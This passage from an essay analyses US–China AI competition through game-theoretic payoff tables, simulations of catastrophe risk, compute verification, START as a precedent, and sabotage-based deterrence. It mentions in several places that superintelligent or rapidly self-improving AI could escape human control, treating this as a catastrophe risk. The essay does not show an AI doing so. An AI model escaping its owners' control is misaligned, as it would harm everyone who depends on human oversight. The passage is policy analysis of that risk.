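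Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Afterward Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi reached a similar understanding with President Biden in 2024 about decisions to use nuclear weapons. None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, and neither government has publicly described what the dialogue has achieved.

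Xi sounds more willing than Trump to coordinate on AI. In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination on safety and for keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's position requires little sacrifice from China, because the country that is behind gains most when everyone slows down. Musk was also behind when he signed the 2023 pause letter. Keeping AI under human control is also compatible with developing it as fast as possible, and Xi has not publicly proposed a limit on speed.

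Chinese developers have said much less than American ones about limits, and Alibaba's roadmap suggests that at least one of them wants to build superintelligence. A company's ambitions don't necessarily reflect a national program, though, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, wrote in 2025 that the two countries could keep AI under control if they worked together. But American restrictions on chip sales make such cooperation harder. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected new restrictions to test the improvement in relations almost as soon as the Shenzhen summit ended.

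### The argument that racing is self-defeating

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a government should not race even if it cares only about its own country. They define racing as letting the wish to be first determine AI policy. The case for racing assumes that AI able to do all human intellectual work is coming soon, that whoever controls it will have a "decisive strategic advantage" (enough superiority to dominate every other country), and that some rival is racing for it or soon will be. The two authors accept these premises at first and change the payoffs one step at a time. The table gives one country's payoffs, and its rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

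| Assumption added | Neither races | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing makes catastrophe much likelier | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation reduces the danger further | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The payoff for a mutual race falls from 2 to 1 because speed leaves less time to prevent disasters. If racing doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Much safety research also involves testing whether a model is dangerous, which achieves little if the government will not let anyone stop. Even perfect alignment would leave other risks, such as a frightened rival starting a war before it falls too far behind. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma at this point.

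The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because the winner may not be able to keep its advantage. A country might need a lead of many AI generations, rather than one, to dominate its rival. The rival could also steal the model. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, AI companies' security generally ranked at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 means withstanding a determined attack by a powerful state. They consider the objection that rapidly self-improving AI might open up a huge lead before anyone could react, but that process is also the most likely to escape its owner's control.

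The case for racing survives these two changes, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. In the third row, a country gets 3 whether it races or not if its rival holds back. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So racing never does worse and sometimes does better. Only the final step, raising the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, gives a country a reason to hold back, turning the contest into an assurance game. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. That threshold is an illustration, because the numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, but it shows how much the argument relies on cooperation being possible and worth a lot.

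Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, which they think is an unrealistic assumption because a country that races gives its rival a reason to follow. Their evidence that no race had begun dates from 2025, when governments were investing little in frontier models. Private companies have since committed hundreds of billions of dollars, so the claim that there is no race fits the governments better than the industry.

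### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

Roussel and colleagues calculate when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve two self-interested countries. A country gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if it loses safely, and −*C* if AI escapes human control, a catastrophe that harms both. *W* is the winner's advantage, and at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. A country that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A country that pauses wins less often but without that risk.

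The table applies their formulas to two equally capable countries. A *C* of 2 means that a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty about the technology | A country pauses if its rival does, when *C* is above | It pauses whatever its rival does, when *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | Low | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all | Moderate | 0.8 | 2.2 |
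| Loser keeps 30% | Low | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds in each row, both countries would pause if they trusted each other and race if they did not. Uncertainty favors a pause because a country that is unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence gains less by racing for it.

A US lead changes these results by making the United States more willing to pause and China less willing to reciprocate. Suppose the winner takes all, uncertainty is moderate, and the United States would win 73% of the time if both countries did the same thing. The United States then pauses whatever China does if *C* is above 0.7. China would probably lose if both countries paused, so it pauses only if *C* is above about 1.6, even when the United States has already paused. At a *C* of 1, the United States would therefore pause and China would race.

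Most people would consider human extinction far more than twice as bad as winning is good, so the disagreement is mainly about how likely extinction is. The model assumes that a country can gain speed only by taking risks, so reducing the danger of racing from 15% to 5% also reduces what racing achieves. With moderate uncertainty, the threshold for joining a mutual pause therefore rises only from 0.8 to 1.2. Many supporters of racing would reject this assumption because they believe the United States can go very fast with hardly any risk.

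Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see the danger as greater, citing opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the creation of national AI safety institutes. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban. Most of their evidence about governments predates 2025, and it looks weaker now that Trump has revoked Biden's order and dismisses fears that AI threatens humanity. Trump's view matters more here than the average opinion of researchers, because a state acts on what its leaders believe.

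### The case for staying ahead

Supporters of racing can accept much of this and still oppose slowing down now. They can argue that a country far enough ahead can slow down when development becomes dangerous without needing its rival to agree, and that giving up the lead would leave it hoping that the rival is careful. They also think it matters who wins. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays influenced officials in Washington, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Amodei shares part of this view and wants pacing that preserves the American lead.

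Gan's simulations partly support this argument. They use the same scenario as Gan's model of three racing companies, but add a foreign rival that is six months behind and keeps developing AI at full speed whatever the leading country does.

| What the leading country does | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance of catastrophe if the danger continues until both finish |
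|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Makes researchers use an older model | 87% | 97% |
| Caps the monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Limits research to 5% of compute and raises safety work to 25% | 41% | 86% |
| Pauses for 12 months, with more safety research | 29% | 94% |

If the first country to finish can end the danger everywhere, for example by disabling its rival's unsafe AI, a one-year pause by the leader alone reduces the chance of catastrophe to 29%. A one-year pause by both countries reduces it only slightly further, to 27%. A leader with a long enough lead would therefore gain little from a short treaty. Better security would help it more. If security halved the rate at which the follower copied the leader, the leader could safely pause for 15 months instead of 12, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 18%.

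In the second column, where the winner can't stop its rival from finishing, the same one-year pause leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe. So the plan to stay ahead and slow down later depends on whether the winner could stop its rival, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt. If it couldn't, sharing safety knowledge would help. The simulations assume that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. If it were equally productive, the risk would fall from 94% to 62%. If it stayed half as productive but the follower adopted half of what the leader learned, the risk would fall to 47%. This is an argument for exchanging safety methods with China even while competing with it, and the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would be a small start.

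The simulations are also evidence against some American proposals. Making researchers use an older model resembles Amodei's waiting period, and a cap on monthly risk resembles the AI Futures Project's limit. Both would make the leader's development safer, but they slow it most near the end, when models are most dangerous, which gives an unrestrained rival time to catch up. Spreading the delay over the whole period works better, but the delay can't be very long. Under Gan's common rule for the three companies, which limits research to 0.06% of compute, the foreign rival would overtake them after about 13.6 months.

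### What inspectors could count and what they would miss

A longer slowdown needs a verifiable agreement. In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, the United States and China would make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matched the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its compute and train AI only in data centers that inspectors had audited.

Inspectors could start by counting chips. A large share of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so inspectors could record each one at the factory and check later that it was where its owner said it was. They would miss chips a country hid before the count began and any made in an undeclared factory. But a small hidden stock would take longer to do the same computation. If 100,000 chips need 29 days to do 10²⁶ operations, 10,000 need about 290 days.

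Data centers are easier to find than chips, because a site with 100,000 chips uses more than 100 megawatts of electricity and needs a lot of cooling. Satellites and power records would reveal most sites of that size. But power use does not show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A government could also spread a training run over many smaller sites, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect progress in distributed computing to make big data centers less necessary.

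Inspectors have to go inside a data center to learn what its chips are doing. They could read the logs and rerun a sample of the training to check that it matched what the company had declared. But they would also see trade secrets and security weaknesses, and neither the Pentagon nor the Chinese army is likely to open its data centers to the other's inspectors. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country. The embedded evaluators Amodei wants would not solve this, because Beijing has no reason to trust people Anthropic invited.

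A secret project on this scale would need a large staff, and any employee might report it. Insiders can reveal things that satellite images can't show, such as a new training method that gets twice as much from the same chips. But US law protects AI employees poorly even when they report to their own government, and a Chinese engineer who told a foreign inspector about a state project could go to prison for espionage. Insiders can also be wrong, and either country could plant a false report to justify breaking the agreement.

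### What START had that an AI treaty would lack

The United States and the Soviet Union faced similar problems when they negotiated START, the 1991 treaty that limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. They declared where their weapons were, and inspectors visited to count them. A 1989 US assessment of START's verification, which Gan cites, distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having time to respond. Inspectors did not have to catch every violation, because some would have made little difference. If the Soviet Union had hidden 50 extra missiles, it would have exceeded the limit by about 3%, which would not have let it disarm the United States.

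START is a good precedent in that it bound two rivals who distrusted each other and limited weapons that were large and expensive. It is a poor precedent in other ways, because AI chips, unlike missiles, become more useful whenever somebody finds a better algorithm, and nearly all of them have civilian customers. A small violation might also be decisive if a hidden AI project could improve itself. And China has never accepted a treaty limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal, so diplomats have no such agreement with China to adapt.

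### Why a pact may run out of time

An agreement to pause AI can hold only as long as each country can detect cheating and respond before it is too late. Gan calls the time available to do this the "response window." If the trailing country cheats, the window is the time it needs to catch up with the paused leader, minus the time the leader needs to restart.

This window shrinks even if nobody cheats, because companies keep installing chips during a pause, if only to serve customers. Gan assumes that compute grows as fast as in the model of three companies, so each country has 16 times as much after two years. A country that started cheating at that point would do its own research four times as fast (the square root of 16) as it could have on the first day. The time it would need to catch up falls from 12 months to 5.7, even though neither country's models have improved.

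Suppose, as Gan does, that keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring. Racing is worth 1. Cheating successfully is worth 3.2, but if the other country finds out in time it restarts its own program, and the cheat gets only 1. If *q* is the chance of getting caught in time, cheating does not pay as long as

3.2 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* ≤ 2.5

which requires *q* to be at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%. Inspectors therefore do not have to be very good. At the start they have 12 months to reach 32%, which they can do if they would take 31 months on average to discover a secret program. After two years they have less than half as long, so they must work about twice as fast, and their work costs twice as much.

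| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost | Better than racing (1)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

From month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.9 months, both countries would rather race than pay to deter cheating, even though inspectors could still deter it at month 24. The five-year pause in Plan A would last more than three times as long as those 18.9 months.

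Several things would change how long the agreement lasts. If a country needed two months to restart its program, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8, and doubling that cost would rule it out from the first day. If the treaty also required both countries to do the same safety research, it would last until month 25.5, because keeping it would be safer and therefore worth more. Limiting the production of new chips should also help, because growth in compute shrinks the window.

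China's progress makes an agreement both more necessary and harder to keep. If the follower were six months behind but had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at the baseline cost of monitoring. This gives the United States a reason to negotiate early, while it has a clear lead, but gives China a reason to wait unless the Americans offer something in return.

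The dates depend on invented payoffs, and Gan says that some of them have no evidence behind them. When Gan replaces the invented risks with those from the simulations, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the agreement can hold only between months 6 and 10. Before month 6, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart, so its threat to restart doesn't deter the follower. If a race carries only a 28% chance of catastrophe, the agreement is worth so little that it fails almost immediately at the baseline cost of monitoring. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that briefly overtaking a paused rival is worth a great deal. In the same simulation, a follower that cheated from the start would pass the leader's frozen models, but the leader would still finish first after restarting on schedule, so a government that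 cared only about who finished first would have much less reason to cheat.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that countries should deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. It calls this mutually assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. A country would begin with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and bomb data centers only as a last resort. The threat needs no treaty, and it reduces the reward for racing because a project that seemed close to winning would be the most likely target.

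Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study but might lead to war. As companies improve their security, cyberattacks could stop working, leaving missile strikes as the only option. A government might bomb a data center that it wrongly believed held a forbidden model. Sabotage also can't destroy a better algorithm, so it would delay progress without stopping it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless, though they think one might if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast. The threat would therefore be least believable early on, when a rival could still stop its project without losing much.
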